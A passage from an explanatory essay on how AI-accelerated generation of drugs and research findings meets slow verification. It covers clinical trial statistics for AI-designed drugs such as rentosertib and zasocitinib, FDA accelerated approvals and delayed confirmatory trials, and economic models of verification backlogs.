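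A new round of NHANES can't remove confounding, since people who struggle to afford food will appear in it too. It also can't show whether low vitamin D or depression came first, because NHANES examines each person only once. To find that out, researchers would have to measure vitamin D in people who aren't depressed and wait to see who becomes depressed.

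## Clinical trials: drugs designed with AI

A company must test a new drug in a clinical trial before selling it, while a journal can publish a link between vitamin D and depression without a trial. AI has shortened the search for drugs to test, but trials still need enough volunteers and enough time for their illness to get better or worse.

### What each phase tests

In Phase I, researchers give a drug to a small group, often of healthy volunteers, to find out which doses are safe and how the body absorbs and removes it. Phase II is usually the first real test of whether the drug helps patients, and it often compares several doses. In Phase III, a larger group takes the drug, usually for longer. Researchers normally assign patients at random to the drug or to a comparison, such as a placebo, which contains no active ingredient. In a double-blind trial, neither the patients nor their doctors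 know who is taking the drug, so their expectations can't bias the results.

Getting a drug from its first human trial to approval took a median of 10 years in 2025, according to IQVIA's *Accelerating drug development from first in human to approval* (2026). IQVIA runs trials for drug companies and publishes statistics on the industry. IQVIA executive Brian O'Dwyer gives medians of 9.7 years for 2023 and 8.9 for 2024 in *Clinical Trials Day and the Changing Equation of R&D Success* (Applied Clinical Trials, 2026).

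Cancer drugs take a little longer. *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* cites an estimate by Sertkaya and colleagues that the three phases average 10.8 years and $670.8 million. The sum includes spending on failed programmes and the cost of tying up money. A cancer drug that enters Phase I has less than a 5% chance of making it through all three phases.

The investment data firm PitchBook puts the average success rate for drugs in general at 40% to 65% in Phase I and 29% in Phase II, according to BioSpace's *AI-Enabled Clinical Improvements Confirm Biotech Hype as Success Rates Rise*. Most drugs that pass Phase I, which tests safety, therefore fail in Phase II, when researchers first look for a benefit.

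### Small effects and large trials

Suppose that 10% of patients with some disease die within a year, and that a new drug lowers this to 5%. In a small trial, luck could easily hide the difference. To have an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual threshold of 0.05, researchers need roughly n patients in each of two groups, where p₁ and p₂ are the death rates without and with the drug:

n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

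The factor 7.84 follows from the 80% and the 0.05. A smaller benefit makes the trial much larger:

| Deaths without the drug | Deaths with the drug | Patients needed in total |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | About 860 |
| 10% | 8% | About 6,400 |
| 10% | 9% | About 27,000 |

Because the formula divides by the square of the difference, halving the benefit roughly quadruples the number of patients needed. If AI found drugs that worked twice as well, companies could test them on about a quarter as many people, a larger saving than any software for managing trials is likely to achieve.

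### Rentosertib

The best-known drug designed with AI is rentosertib, which Insilico Medicine is developing for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that gradually scars the lungs. Existing drugs can slow the scarring but not reverse it. Insilico used AI to identify the protein TNIK as a possible cause of the scarring, and then to design a molecule that blocks TNIK.

*A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models* reports that the work took about 18 months from finding the target to choosing the molecule. *AI in Drug Discovery* says that the conventional route from a target to Phase I often takes three to six years. That route also includes the safety studies between choosing a molecule and giving it to people, so the real saving is smaller than the difference between the two figures.

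After a Phase I trial in 78 healthy people, Insilico tested rentosertib on 71 patients in China in a Phase IIa trial. *A Scoping Review of Emerging Treatments in the Pipeline* describes the trial's design, and Xu and colleagues published the results in *Nature Medicine* in 2025. Patients had an equal chance of receiving 30 mg once a day, 30 mg twice a day, 60 mg once a day, or a placebo. They took it for 12 weeks while continuing their usual medication.

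The researchers measured forced vital capacity, the amount of air a person can breathe out after a full breath. *The Shared Pathological Niche in Pulmonary Fibrosis* reports that it rose by an average of 98.4 millilitres (mL) in the group taking 60 mg once a day and fell by 20.3 mL in the placebo group, a difference of 118.7 mL.

With only about 18 patients in each group, that difference is very uncertain. If the change in lung capacity varies between patients with a standard deviation of 200 mL, the 95% confidence interval for the drug's benefit runs from about −12 to 249 mL, so the drug might do nothing or might work twice as well as it seemed to. On the same assumption, a trial of this size could reliably detect only a benefit of about 190 mL or more. Insilico reports that higher doses tended to work better, which makes chance a less likely explanation. But the 98.4 mL figure comes from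 the best of three doses, and the best of several noisy results tends to overstate the true effect.

The trial's main purpose was to test safety, and it was also small for that. Some patients had liver problems, diarrhoea or low potassium. If a serious side effect affects one patient in 100, there was only a 41% chance that even one of the roughly 53 people who took rentosertib would have it.

Phase III should give a much clearer answer. Insilico Medicine's *Insilico Initiates Phase III Clinical Trial for Rentosertib* (2026) says the trial will follow 320 patients for 52 weeks, and the company announced the first dose on 9 September. Excélsior's *Medicamento descubierto por IA entra en ensayo de Fase III* adds that 47 Chinese centres will take part and that the main measure is how fast patients lose lung capacity. If half the patients take a placebo and the standard deviation is still 200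 mL, the trial could reliably detect a benefit as small as about 63 mL, roughly half of what Phase IIa found. A year's change probably varies more than 12 weeks' change, so the smallest benefit it could reliably detect may be larger.

Insilico also planned a 60-patient Phase IIa trial in the United States, which could show whether the drug has a similar effect outside China.

### The part of a trial that AI could shorten

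Zuojun Xu, who leads the Phase III trial, expects final approval three to four years after the trial starts, if all goes well (quoted in Insilico Medicine's September announcement, 2026). Each patient takes the drug for only one year. Much of the remaining time is spent finding patients, analysing the data and waiting for regulators.

Faster enrolment could save the most time. According to O'Dwyer, the industry's typical enrolment time was 16.3 months in 2025, up from 14.9 the year before. If Insilico needs 16.3 months to enrol 320 patients, each of the 47 centres has to find one patient about every ten weeks, and the last patient will finish the treatment 28 months after the trial began. Software that halved the enrolment time would cut the total to 20 months. Even if every patient joined on the first day, the trial would take a year.

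According to O'Dwyer, companies already use AI to set up trials, identify suitable patients and handle data. They are also exploring whether it can shorten the gaps between trials, when a company decides whether to continue, arranges staff and prepares the next documents. These gaps grew by three months in 2025, according to the IQVIA Institute's *Global R&D Trends 2026* (2026). No patients take part in a trial during a gap, so companies could in principle shorten it without learning any less about the drug.

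The length of a trial also depends on the disease. Psoriasis, which causes scaly patches on the skin, can clear within 16 weeks of treatment, so a trial can measure the main result quickly. In a cancer trial that measures survival, researchers may have to wait years for enough patients to die.

Companies can sometimes save time by recruiting more patients. If a trial needs 300 relapses to show clearly whether a drug works, and 10% of patients relapse each year, a company can follow 1,000 patients for roughly three years or 3,000 for one. However, the one-year trial cannot show whether the drug still works in the third year.

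### Zasocitinib and the drugs that companies dropped

Zasocitinib, a daily pill for psoriasis, is closer to approval than rentosertib. BioSpace's *Takeda’s AI-designed pill bests BMS’ Sotyktu in head-to-head psoriasis trial* describes it as designed with AI. The Japanese company Takeda bought it from Nimbus Therapeutics in 2022 for $4 billion upfront. Zasocitinib blocks the same protein as Sotyktu, a pill already on the market, so Takeda had good reason to expect that blocking it would help patients, and mainly had to find out how well the new molecule worked. With rentosertib, Insilico is also testing whether TNIK is the right protein to block.

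Two Phase III trials of zasocitinib enrolled 1,801 patients. Fierce Biotech's *Takeda’s zasocitinib proves ‘top-notch’ for difficult-to-treat psoriasis in phase 3 update* gives the share whose scalp was clear or almost clear after 16 weeks:

| Treatment | First trial | Second trial |
|---|---|---|
| Zasocitinib | 77% | 74% |
| Otezla, an older pill | 42% | 30% |
| Placebo | 7% | 13% |

With differences this large, a few dozen patients would have been enough to show that zasocitinib beats a placebo. The other patients presumably served mostly to reveal uncommon side effects. In a separate trial against Sotyktu, more than 35% of patients taking zasocitinib had completely clear skin after 16 weeks, over 2.5 times the rate for Sotyktu. Takeda says the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has accepted its application and should decide in the first quarter of 2027. Approval would be good evidence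 that AI can help design an effective molecule, but weak evidence that it can work out what causes a disease.

Recursion, an American company that uses AI to find drugs, had less success with REC-994. The drug was meant to treat cerebral cavernous malformation, in which clusters of abnormal blood vessels form in the brain and can bleed. *AI in Drug Discovery* reports that Recursion found limited efficacy, which contributed to the company reorganising its drug programmes. In May 2025, after merging with its rival Exscientia, Recursion shelved three drugs to cut costs, according to Fortune's *The AI drug breakthrough is taking a long time to arrive* (2025).

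Companies have dropped other AI-derived drugs without testing whether they worked. Exscientia stopped one programme after a competitor's data suggested that drugs of that kind had little effect. Another drug, DSP-1181, got no further than Phase I even though it seemed safe. *Artificial Intelligence in Small-Molecule Drug Discovery* notes that such decisions often depend on competition and business strategy as well as on the drug. Dropping drugs can shrink the backlog of those awaiting trials, even though nobody has found out whether the dropped drugs would have helped patients.

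### Success rates and the label "AI-discovered"

Jayatunga and colleagues (2024) made an early attempt to count how often AI-discovered drugs succeed. They searched the pipelines of more than 100 companies built around AI and found 75 drugs that had entered trials since 2015. According to the summary of their results in *The Omics‐Driven Machine Learning Path to Cost‐Effective Precision Medicine*, 21 of 24 drugs succeeded in Phase I (about 87%) and 4 of 10 succeeded in Phase II.

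These samples are too small for firm conclusions. The Phase I result is compatible with a true success rate between 68% and 97%, and even the low end of that range is slightly above the industry's 40% to 65%. The Phase II result is compatible with a true rate between 12% and 74%. If one of the four successful drugs had failed, the Phase II rate would have been 30%, almost exactly PitchBook's industry average.

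The label "AI-discovered" covered molecules and vaccines that AI had helped to design, old drugs for which AI had found a new use, and drugs aimed at a target that AI had picked. An old drug with a known safety record ought to pass Phase I more often than a new molecule, whether or not AI found the new use.

One explanation for the pattern is that Phase I mostly tests the molecule, while Phase II tests the idea about the disease. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* suggests that AI has become good at producing molecules that the body tolerates, but has not yet made hitting a given target more likely to help patients. Bender and colleagues offer another explanation, summarised in *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery*. Most AI programmes work on well-understood biology and on chemistry less likely to cause safety problems, so their drugs might have done well in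 Phase I even without AI.

More recent data show a similar pattern. Roland (2026), in *IQVIA Institute's Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal*, compares drug programmes at small companies with and without AI. Over the latest three years, 75% of the AI programmes succeeded in Phase I, a much higher rate than for comparable programmes without AI. In Phase II, the two groups succeeded about equally often. Too few AI programmes had finished Phase III to analyse. This comparison is fairer than comparing AI programmes with the whole industry, because the companies are similar in size, but the sample is still small. Industry-wide success rates did not change.

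Nobody seems to have a reliable current count of AI-derived drugs in each phase. *Development and application of artificial intelligence in traditional Chinese medicine* gives figures for 2023, when 102 programmes from 43 companies had reached trials:

| Phase | AI drug programmes in 2023 |
|---|---|
| I | 56 |
| II | 41 |
| III | 5 |

The total is well above Jayatunga's 75, which shows how much the count depends on the definition. As of October 2026, no drug that AI discovered or designed had full FDA approval, according to IntuitionLabs' *AI Drug Discovery FDA Approvals* (2026), a review by a company that writes about AI in the drug industry. The median time from first human trial to approval is 10 years, and hardly any of these drugs were in trials before 2015, so the lack of approvals is weak evidence of whether they work.

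### Trial numbers and the missing flood

If AI were producing drugs faster than companies could test them, one would expect the number of trials, or at least of drugs in early development, to rise. Companies started 5,316 trials in 2019, 5,302 in 2023 and 5,318 in 2024, according to IQVIA's *Global Trends in R&D 2025* (2025). In 2025 the number fell slightly in most areas of medicine.

The total number of drugs in development has also stopped growing. Fierce Biotech's *Biopharma R&D pipeline shrinks for 1st time in 30 years* reports figures from Citeline, a firm that has tracked drug development since the 1980s. Citeline's count rose from 5,995 in 2001 to 23,875 in 2025, then fell to 22,940 at the start of 2026. A change in data collection probably inflated the 2025 figure. Ian Lloyd of Citeline told Eisberg (2026, *Pharma R&D*) that the total had probably been fairly flat for several years.

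BioSpace's *Pharma Pipeline Stalls for First Time in Decades* reports that the number of drugs rose in each of the three trial phases, while the number not yet in trials fell sharply. A surge in AI-designed drugs should appear first in the latter group. Citeline may be missing some early projects because companies can keep them secret, but there is no sign that drugs awaiting trials are accumulating.

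The reason the number of trials stays flat is less clear. Hospitals have handled more in the past. Figures in a presentation for the think tank ITIF (2024) add up to about 6,250 trial starts in 2021, 18% more than in 2024. But 2021 is a poor guide because many people were eager to join COVID-19 trials during the pandemic. Capacity can also shift towards a promising field. Trial starts for obesity drugs have increased more than fivefold in a decade, according to IQVIA's *Therapeutic areas driving clinical trial growth* (2026).

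The longer median enrolment time is weak evidence that patients or hospital staff are getting scarcer. Cancer trials fill more slowly than others, and they made up a larger share of the trials that finished enrolling, which raised the overall median. The IQVIA Institute found that cancer trials themselves enrolled patients faster in 2025. O'Dwyer says that investigators face more work without a matching increase in capacity, though his company sells services to relieve that pressure.

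Funding has become harder to find. Investors made more than 40 deals with AI drug companies in 2021, worth about $1.8 billion, according to Fortune. In 2025 they had made fewer than 20 by September, worth about half as much. Science Friday's *AI Was Supposed To Discover New Drugs. Where Are They?* (2025) reports that many start-ups had closed. Small companies start 68% of all trials, and one that runs short of money has to choose which drugs to test, as Recursion did. So companies seem to drop many candidates before a queue can form, although nobody has counted how many.

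Many drugs still have no final answer. In August 2025, 10,501 new medicines were in clinical development and another 200 or so were awaiting registration, according to NPDUIS's *Meds Pipeline Monitor 2026* (2026), a Canadian government publication. Companies worldwide launched only 79 new drugs that year. But many of the 10,501 are already in a trial, unlike a predicted crystal that nobody has tried to make. Because regulators require the trials, few patients take these drugs outside them, except where a regulator grants approval early. This requirement delays useful drugs, but it also keeps verification debt low.

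AI could still create a queue at the later, more expensive phases. Suppose 100 drugs enter Phase I, and 29% of those that reach Phase II pass it. If half pass Phase I, about 15 drugs reach Phase III. If 75% pass Phase I, as in IQVIA's sample of AI programmes, about 22 do. Companies would then need roughly 50% more Phase III trials, which require the most patients, for the same number of starting drugs. Phase II would be no better at picking out the drugs that work.

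### Simulated patients

Regulators have started to set rules for AI in drug development, but these steps don't remove the need to test a drug on patients. Roland reports that the FDA has released draft guidance on how companies may use AI in their applications. Japan's regulator has created the post of Chief AI Technology Officer and published a plan for using AI in its own work.

A simulation could, however, reduce the number of patients a trial needs. Researchers can train a model on the records of earlier patients and use it to predict how each new patient would do without the drug. They compare each patient's actual result with the prediction, which removes some of the variation between patients. If the predictions have a correlation of r with the actual results, the number of patients needed falls by a fraction r². With a correlation of 0.5, a trial like rentosertib's could enroll 240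 patients instead of 320. Poor predictions would reduce the number only slightly, but they would not make the drug look better than it is, because researchers still assign patients to the drug or the placebo at random.

Replacing the entire placebo group with a model's predictions would require fewer patients than replacing part of it, but would be much riskier. In rentosertib's Phase IIa trial, patients on the placebo lost an average of 20.3 mL of lung capacity in 12 weeks. If the researchers had instead relied on a model that predicted a loss of 60 mL, the drug would have seemed about 40 mL better than it did, and giving it to more patients would not have corrected the error.

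## Drug regulation: approvals granted before the confirming trial

The FDA sometimes lets a company sell a drug before any trial has shown that it helps patients, on condition that the company later completes a trial to test whether it does. The FDA introduced this procedure, called accelerated approval, in 1992 in response to the AIDS crisis. The backlog of unconfirmed approvals is unusually well documented because the FDA publishes lists of the cancer drugs that still need a confirmatory trial, with the date by which each company originally agreed to report.

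### What a surrogate endpoint can miss

A clinical endpoint measures how patients feel, how well they function or how long they live. A surrogate endpoint is a laboratory or imaging measure, such as tumour size, that researchers use to predict a clinical endpoint. Its main advantage is speed, since a tumour can shrink within months while a survival trial may take years.

The FDA grants ordinary approval on the basis of some surrogates. It accepts LDL cholesterol, for example, because a large body of evidence shows that lowering it prevents heart disease. For accelerated approval, a surrogate only has to be "reasonably likely" to predict a benefit, and the disease must be serious. *Strengthening the FDA's Accelerated Approval Pathway* (Kaltenboeck, Ollendorf and Emond, 2026), a report from an institute that assesses drug prices, stresses that even a surrogate that correlates with patients'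 outcomes is useful only if changing it with a drug also changes those outcomes.

The Alzheimer's drug Aduhelm shows how approval before a confirming trial can go wrong. People with Alzheimer's have deposits of the protein amyloid beta in their brains. Clearing the deposits should slow a patient's decline if they damage neurons, but if they are mostly a by-product of the disease, a brain scan can improve while the patient gets worse.

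Aduhelm cleared amyloid deposits, but the FDA's outside advisers found the evidence that it helped patients inadequate and voted against ordinary approval. In June 2021 the FDA granted accelerated approval instead, and three of the advisers resigned. Biogen initially charged $56,000 a year for the drug and dropped it three years after the approval, according to Newsmax's *Report Calls for More Scrutiny in FDA Drug Approvals* (2026). Companies have run large trials of eight antibodies that clear amyloid. Kaltenboeck and colleagues report that only two, donanemab and lecanemab, showed any sign of slowing patients' decline.

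A surrogate also leaves out harm a drug does elsewhere in the body. The FDA granted Oxbryta accelerated approval for sickle cell disease in 2019. Later data showed that patients taking it had more of the disease's painful crises and a higher risk of death, and Pfizer withdrew it in 2024.

Even a good surrogate has to change by enough to matter. Boys with Duchenne muscular dystrophy make hardly any dystrophin, a protein muscles need. Senior FDA staff thought a drug would have to raise dystrophin to at least 10% of the normal level to be reasonably likely to help. In trials of Exondys 51, the level stayed below 1%, but the FDA approved the drug in 2016.

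### How many trials were late

After the Aduhelm decision, the inspector general of the US health department examined the FDA's records. HHS OIG's *Delays in Confirmatory Trials for Drug Applications Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval* (2022) covers all 278 accelerated approvals that the FDA's main drug centre granted from 1992 to 2021:

| Status in May 2022 | Approvals |
|---|---|
| Confirmatory trials incomplete | 104 |
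| At least one trial past its original completion date | 35 of the 104 |
| Trials late by more than five years | 4 of the 35 |

Most of the 104 approvals with unfinished trials were still on schedule, and an unfinished trial is normal for a recent approval. But 35 were late, and Medicare and Medicaid, the public insurance programmes, spent more than $18 billion on the 18 drugs involved from 2018 to 2021. The money was not necessarily wasted, since some of those drugs may work, but their benefit had not been confirmed.

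Ian Liu, Aaron Kesselheim and Edward Cliff studied what eventually happened to cancer drugs, in a paper published in *JAMA* in 2024. They counted each use of a drug separately, because a company can receive approval for one cancer and later for another. For 46 uses approved from 2013 to 2017, they had more than five years of follow-up. AACR, the cancer research association that hosted the presentation, reports that only 43% had shown a clinical benefit in confirmatory trials. RAPS (2024) gives the outcomes:

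| Outcome | Uses |
|---|---|
| Converted to regular approval | 29 |
| Withdrawn | 10 |
| Trials still running after a median of 6.3 years | 7 |

Twenty of the 46 uses (43%) had a demonstrated benefit, and at least nine others received regular approval without one. The true share could be lower, according to OncLive's *In 5 Year Span of FDA Accelerated Approvals in Cancer*, because Liu and colleagues had to rely on other published results for the seven uses whose trials were still running.

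The FDA can convert such approvals because confirmatory trials often measure another surrogate. A common one is progression-free survival, the time until the cancer grows or the patient dies. Naci, Shahzad and colleagues (2025), in *Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs*, looked at 51 uses whose approvals had been converted. They found evidence of longer survival for 25 and evidence of no survival benefit for 15. For the other 11, the effect on survival was unknown.

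Some of those 15 may still prolong life. Patients in the comparison group often switch to the new drug once their cancer grows, which narrows any difference in survival between the two groups. A trial can therefore finish on time without showing conclusively whether the drug prolongs life.

The FDA also sometimes approves a drug whose trial failed. Children who took Elevidys, a gene therapy for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, improved by 2.6 points on a 34-point scale of movement, compared with 1.9 points for those on a placebo. The difference was too small to rule out chance. The FDA gave Elevidys full approval for patients who can still walk, partly because families valued improvements in tasks such as getting up from the floor. The trial was too small to test those improvements separately.

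### Avastin, from approval to withdrawal

Avastin was already on sale for other cancers when the FDA gave it accelerated approval on 22 February 2008 for use with a chemotherapy drug against one type of advanced breast cancer. In the first trial, Avastin had delayed tumour growth but had not prolonged life.

Four confirmatory trials followed. According to Kaltenboeck and colleagues, none showed a benefit on either measure, and deaths caused by the treatment were one reason patients did not live longer. In late 2010 the FDA announced that it would seek to withdraw the approval. Genentech, the manufacturer, appealed, and the FDA held public hearings. *Withdrawn*, the FDA's list of cancer approvals that have ended, gives the withdrawal date as 18 November 2011.

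Doctors could therefore prescribe Avastin for this use for almost four years, and the appeal took up the last of them. Many of the people Kaltenboeck and colleagues interviewed nevertheless regard it as an example of the system working, because the trials were completed and the FDA acted on the results. Makena, a drug meant to prevent premature birth, took much longer to remove. It was withdrawn 30 months after the FDA proposed doing so.

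### The case for earlier access

People with a fatal disease may die while they wait for a trial to finish. In September 2014 the FDA granted accelerated approval to Keytruda, which helps the immune system attack tumours, for advanced melanoma. Further trials confirmed the benefit, and the FDA granted full approval in 2015. More patients now survive ten years with Keytruda than with earlier treatments. Merck, which makes Keytruda, says accelerated approval made it available about three years sooner.

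Naci and colleagues estimated how many years of life early access to drugs added for cancer patients on Medicare, which mainly covers people aged 65 and over. They included 90 uses approved from 2012 to 2020 and counted only patients who received a drug before the FDA converted or withdrew the approval, or before the end of 2020. These 178,708 patients gained an estimated 76,164 years of life, an average of about five months each.

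Most of the gain, 68%, came from three approvals, two for lung cancer and one for melanoma. About 17% of the patients took drugs for uses that the FDA later withdrew, and in 2020 that share reached 26%. The estimate could be too low because it counts no gain for drugs without survival data. It also excludes improvements in quality of life.

Early access cost Medicare an extra $20.1 billion, or about $263,000 per year of life gained, which is more than the $100,000 to $150,000 that American economists often treat as good value. The cost per year of life gained was about $26,000 for melanoma and $4.5 million for breast cancer. Three of the six breast cancer uses prolonged life. The FDA took an average of 16 months to settle the status of those three and 36 months for the others, so patients had more time to take the drugs that didn't prolong life.

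The National Pharmaceutical Council, whose members include Biogen and Eli Lilly, told Reuters that the procedure is "largely working as intended" and that its benefits outweigh its risks. Naci's figures support the claim that patients as a group gained, though most took drugs with no proven survival benefit.

### The 2022 reform

The FDA had long recommended that companies start the confirmatory trial before approval, but could not require it. Jacqueline Corrigan-Curay, a senior FDA official, said at a conference that if a drug met all the other criteria, "we couldn't say no", RAPS reported. More than a year after approval, some companies had not enrolled any patients or even completed a trial plan, according to Crowell & Moring's *New Draft Guidance From FDA*.

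In December 2022 Congress authorized the FDA to require that the confirming trial be under way before approval. Under the FDA's later draft guidance, a trial is under way if it has begun to enrol patients, is making progress and has a realistic completion date. The FDA can also set enrolment targets and deadlines, and can withdraw an approval through a faster procedure. Companies must report their progress every 180 days instead of once a year.

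Companies seem to have responded quickly. The trade publication Pink Sheet's *FDORA Effect* (2024) reports that ten of the 11 new products with accelerated approvals in 2023 had a confirmatory trial under way or completed when the FDA approved them. The exception was a vaccine for a tropical disease. In 2024 the FDA turned down an application because the confirmatory part of the trial had not started enrolling, according to Premier Research's *Accelerated Approval and Confirmatory Trials*. The FDA still grants accelerated approvals under the new rules, including 14 in 2025 by early December.

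Starting the confirmatory trial before approval should shorten the wait for full approval. Pink Sheet's *Accelerated Approvals Convert Much Faster If Confirmatory Trial Already Underway* cites FDA data on cancer drugs, which took an average of three years to convert to full approval if the trial was running at the time of accelerated approval and 4.9 years if it started later. Part of that gap is the head start itself, and companies that plan ahead may also run better trials.

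The first contested withdrawal under the new procedure was also faster than Avastin's, which took 11 months. The FDA approved Pepaxto, a drug for the blood cancer multiple myeloma, on 26 February 2021 and withdrew the approval on 23 February 2024, seven months after proposing to do so. But withdrawals of cancer approvals had already surged before the reform, with 14 in 2021 and 2022 combined and nine in the next two years, according to the FDA's list.

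The backlog has not disappeared. On 23 July 2026 FDA's *Ongoing*, its list of cancer approvals that await confirmation, had 56 entries, and 18 were past their original due date:

| Date of approval | Awaiting confirmation | Past the original due date |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2023 | 26 | 13 |
| From 2023 | 30 | 5 |

The lower number in the second row is weak evidence that the reform works, because the other 25 trials were not due yet. Some companies may also have delivered their results already, since an entry stays on the list until the FDA updates the drug's label or announces a change. The overdue share, 32%, is close to the 34% the inspector general found for all drug types in 2022.

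Studies disagree about whether confirmation has become faster. Liu and colleagues found that between 2013 and 2017 the time to withdrawal fell from 9.9 to 3.6 years but the time to conversion rose from 1.6 to 3.6 years, according to AACR's *Accelerated Approval of Cancer Drugs*. Kaltenboeck and colleagues cite an analysis showing that the average time to conversion fell from 4.3 years in 1992–2013 to 2.3 years in 2014–2024. If that analysis groups drugs by approval date, the recent average is too low, because a drug approved in 2022 can appear in it only if it converted within about two years.

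These lists also leave out many drugs that the FDA approved on a surrogate. RAPS's *Researchers concerned by underutilization of accelerated approval in oncology* (July 2026) describes a study of two decades of adult cancer drug approvals, most of which were regular approvals that extended a drug to further uses on the basis of surrogates. Regular approvals do not carry the same duty as accelerated ones to confirm the benefit afterwards, so nobody counts their confirming trials as late.

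### Why confirmation is slow

Before approval, many patients can get a new drug only by joining a trial. If the trial assigns half of its patients to the drug, they have a 50% chance of receiving it. After approval, a doctor can prescribe it, and joining such a trial means accepting a 50% chance of not receiving the drug.

Folotyn, a drug for a rare lymphoma, shows how long a confirmatory trial can be delayed after approval. The FDA approved it on 24 September 2009, when no such trial was under way. Doctors began using it in standard care, which made it harder to find patients for a trial. The company also had not worked out a safe dose for combining Folotyn with chemotherapy, and in 2019 the drug passed to another manufacturer. The final report was due in June 2017, but the current manufacturer expects to finish a new trial in 2030, 21 years after approval. The FDA had asked for a trial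 that would also test Beleodaq, another lymphoma drug, which has gone unconfirmed since 2014.

Companies also have little financial reason to hurry. Suppose a drug earns $200 million a year from one use, and those sales will stop if its confirmatory trial fails but otherwise continue much as before. If the trial has a 40% chance of failing, finishing it a year later is worth an average of $80 million in extra sales. With a 10% chance of failure, the delay is worth only $20 million, so the companies with the most doubtful drugs gain the most from delay.

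The evidence fits this pattern but doesn't prove that companies delay on purpose. *Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines* found that companies completed trials faster for cancer drugs that turned out to have larger benefits. Larger benefits take fewer patients to detect, which could explain the result without deliberate delay. Manufacturers told Kaltenboeck and colleagues that the vast majority of companies act in good faith.

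Insurers could give companies a reason to finish their confirming trials sooner. One, Independence Blue Cross, announced that it would not cover drugs with accelerated approval for their first 18 months. That avoids paying for ineffective drugs, but it also keeps patients from getting effective ones. Kaltenboeck and colleagues would instead tie the price to the evidence and adjust it as results arrive. A company with an effective drug would then lose money for as long as its trial was late.

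Small companies may want to finish their confirmatory trials quickly but be unable to afford it. In August 2026 the FDA granted accelerated approval to Tudriqev, a melanoma treatment from the biotechnology company Replimune. According to Asianet Newsable's *Replimune's First Commercial Drug Arrives*, tumours shrank substantially or disappeared in 22 of 91 patients (24.2%). The confirmatory trial is already running, as the reform intended, but complete survival data are not due until 2030, and Replimune expected its cash to last only until early 2027. Sales of Tudriqev could help pay for the trial. If the money runs out before the trial ends, the FDA can withdraw the approval, but doctors still won't know whether the treatment prolongs life.

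## Whether faster generation must lengthen the queue

The speed of generation alone doesn't determine how long a queue becomes. AI has sped up the design of new drugs, yet there is no sign that more drugs are waiting for trials. By contrast, papers based on public health surveys have multiplied, and hardly anyone tests their findings on new people. Economists and computer scientists have given several general reasons to expect a backlog, and one economic model describes how scientists could avoid much of the harm by making better choices about what to test.

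### The tasks that stay slow

Cory-Wright expresses the common view in *Science's biggest AI challenge isn't discovery* that laboratory experiments, clinical trials and peer review can't easily grow as fast as the supply of AI-generated ideas. The economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones had already argued more generally in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2017) that if every task is essential, growth depends on the tasks that are hardest to improve.

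Suppose a share s of the work becomes a times as fast and the rest stays as slow as before. If each project needs both kinds of work, total output rises by a factor of

1 / (s/a + 1 − s)

This is Amdahl's law again, applied to a whole economy. If AI speeds up one third of the work:

| Speed of that third | Increase in total output |
|---|---|
| 2 times | 20% |
| 10 times | 43% |
| 100 times | 49% |
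| Unlimited | 50% |

The last row matches Charles Jones's estimate that even unlimited automation of all cognitive labour, about a third of the economy, would raise output by only 50%. Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026) report this estimate in *AI in Science*, along with a model by Jones and Tonetti in which automation leaves output just 4% above its earlier path after 20 years and 19% after 40.

These figures explain why the number of checked results may grow slowly, but they don't show that unchecked results will pile up. A company that can't afford to test more drugs can stop designing new ones. A backlog forms only if people gain something by producing unchecked results.

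### Rewards for skipping the check

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, describe such a reward. In their model, computing power keeps lowering the cost of automating a task, while the cost of verifying the work depends on human time and on how long feedback takes. They sort tasks into four zones:

| Zone | Automating the task | Verifying the work | Possible scientific example |
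|---|---|---|---|
| Safe Industrial | Cheap | Affordable | A short formal proof |
| Runaway Risk | Cheap | Unaffordable | A survey paper that claims a cause |
| Human Artisan | Hard | Affordable | A difficult synthesis with an easily measured product |
| Pure Tacit | Hard | Unaffordable | Choosing a question that will matter in 20 years |

Backlogs should form in the Runaway Risk Zone, because skipping the check can be profitable there. Suppose a company can release an AI-generated result immediately or first spend $30,000 to check it. One result in 20 is wrong, and a wrong one causes $1 million in damage, of which the company bears $200,000. Skipping the check costs the company $10,000 on average, $20,000 less than checking. But the total damage averages $50,000, more than the cost of the check. Catalini and colleagues propose liability rules that would make companies bear more of this damage.

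The argument is theoretical, but the software company that He and colleagues studied behaved much as the argument predicts. The company merged about nine times as many changes without human review as before, although nobody has shown that this caused much damage.

Mathematics fits the model less well. Catalini and colleagues assume that human understanding limits verification, yet proof checkers accepted 17 million lines of Lean code that nobody had read. People still had to confirm that the theorem's statement was right, but that was a tiny fraction of the work. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* also warns that AI checkers can miss the same errors as the AI they check. This applies to language models that review papers or code, but much less to Lean's kernel, which follows fixed rules.

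The model also includes a slower effect. Experts learn to judge work by first doing routine work, so automating that work could leave fewer experts in the next generation. A field's checking capacity would then shrink, and its queue could lengthen even if its output stayed the same.

### Output and progress

Narayanan and Kapoor argued in *Could AI slow science?* (July 2025) that producing more papers can itself slow science. They compared AI companies' efforts to adding lanes to a highway when the traffic is waiting at a toll booth.

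The number of papers published each year grew about 500-fold between 1900 and 2015, but the available measures of progress did not grow to match. When Patrick Collison and Michael Nielsen asked scientists to compare Nobel-winning discoveries from the 1910s to the 1980s, they rated the later ones about as important as the earlier ones, despite far higher spending on research. Bloom and colleagues found that each researcher contributes less than before to improving computer chips, crop yields and life expectancy.

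All such measures have weaknesses. Of the papers behind the 1970 Nobel Prizes, 90% were less than 20 years old, compared with 50% in 2015. The drop could mean that major discoveries have become rarer, or that prize committees take longer to recognise them. Another measure, which uses citations to identify papers that disrupt their field, doesn't classify AlphaFold as disruptive. Narayanan and Kapoor think it is very clear that progress has slowed relative to effort, but less clear whether total progress has slowed.

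Narayanan and Kapoor's main explanation is limited attention. If a scientist can read 200 papers a year and the field grows from 2,000 papers a year to 20,000, the share they can read falls from a tenth to a hundredth. Chu and Evans, whom Narayanan and Kapoor quote, found that readers in very large fields concentrate on papers that are already famous, so a good new idea may never get enough attention for anyone to test it.

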